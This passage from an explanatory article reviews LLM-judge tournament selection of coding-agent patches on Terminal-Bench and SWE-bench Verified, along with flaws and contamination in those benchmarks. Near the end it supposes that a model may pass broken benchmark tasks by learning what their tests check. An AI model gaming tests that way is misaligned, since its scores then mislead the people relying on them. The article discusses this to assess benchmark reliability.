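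The average gains were smaller. On pairs of trajectories from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as the number of probabilities in the average increased from 1 to 20. Increasing the number of repetitions from 1 to 16 raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, with diminishing returns. Accuracy was 75.2% to 76.4% with each criterion alone and 78.3% with all three together.

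The judge sees two trajectories at a time, and a logistic formula turns the difference between their ratings into a probability that one is better. Comparing every pair would be costly because each comparison takes 24 judgements (three criteria, eight repetitions). Kwok and colleagues use a cheaper tournament:

1. Place the N candidates in a random ring and compare each with its neighbours. Every candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, so a preference for one position cancels out on average.
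2. Choose the k candidates with the best results as pivots.
3. Compare every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
4. Return the candidate with the highest average preference over all its comparisons.

The number of comparisons is at most

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

For 20 candidates and 3 pivots, this takes 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons, compared with 190 in a full round-robin. The actual number is slightly lower because the tournament doesn't repeat pairs from the ring. On Terminal-Bench, with 20 attempts at each of 89 tasks, a single attempt solved 52.6% of tasks, selection with three pivots solved 66.2%, and selection with the full round-robin solved 67.4%, about one task more.

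On SWE-bench Verified, the pool held only three patches per issue, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. A ring of three contains every pair, so this result does not test the tournament that compares fewer pairs. Kwok and colleagues report a score of 78.2%, which they present as the best result on the benchmark. The three models averaged 76.1% and the oracle reached 84.4%, so selection recovered (78.2 − 76.1) / (84.4 − 76.1), or about 25%, of the gap. The gain over Claude Opus 4.5 alone, which scored 76.8%, is 1.4 points, or seven issues.

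That is far below the 78% that a tournament recovered on GPT-5.4 nano's patches, but those pools were larger and often held several correct patches. Here, when Opus's own patch was wrong, any correct patch came from a model with a slightly lower score.

### How reliable SWE-bench Verified is

The benchmark may also account for part of that gap. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the benchmark. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details of one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention.

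In one of these tasks, the issue is a request for Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, to include type hints in its diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. If one of 16 attempts uses the right name, the issue counts as solved under oracle selection, but a selector has no fair way to identify that patch.

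OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe other models for memorised copies of the original fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from one fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another fix from little more than the task's identifier. Both models supplied patches for the pool that Kwok and colleagues used. Judges are trained on the same public code, so a judge could favour the patch that resembles a fix it has memorised. A selector built on a strong judge may then do better on this benchmark than on a private project, and comparing selectors on identical patches does not remove that advantage.

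Estimates of how much contamination inflates scores vary. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the cases it identified as contaminated, which lowered the scores of the ten leading systems by up to 11.8%. The relative drop was below 10% on tasks that take a person up to an hour and above 20% on those that take one to four hours. A selector can usually improve results most on these harder tasks.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding that models recall the right file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on projects outside the benchmark. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that differences between the projects, or the benchmark's clearer issue descriptions, could also explain such a gap. Its own audit found many tasks exposed to contamination but confirmed fewer cases of actual contamination.

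OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July, after an audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Jiang, Lo and Liu report that Claude Fable 5 resolves 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If the audit is right, the model must pass at least a third of the broken tasks, either because their tests are too lenient or because the model has learned what they check.

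Benchmarks such as SWE-bench-Live keep adding new issues, which limits how much a model can have memorized, but collecting issues automatically makes task quality harder to guarantee. The survey recommends fixed benchmarks for comparing methods and continually updated ones for measuring the latest models. A selector that uses a recent model as its judge needs testing on both.
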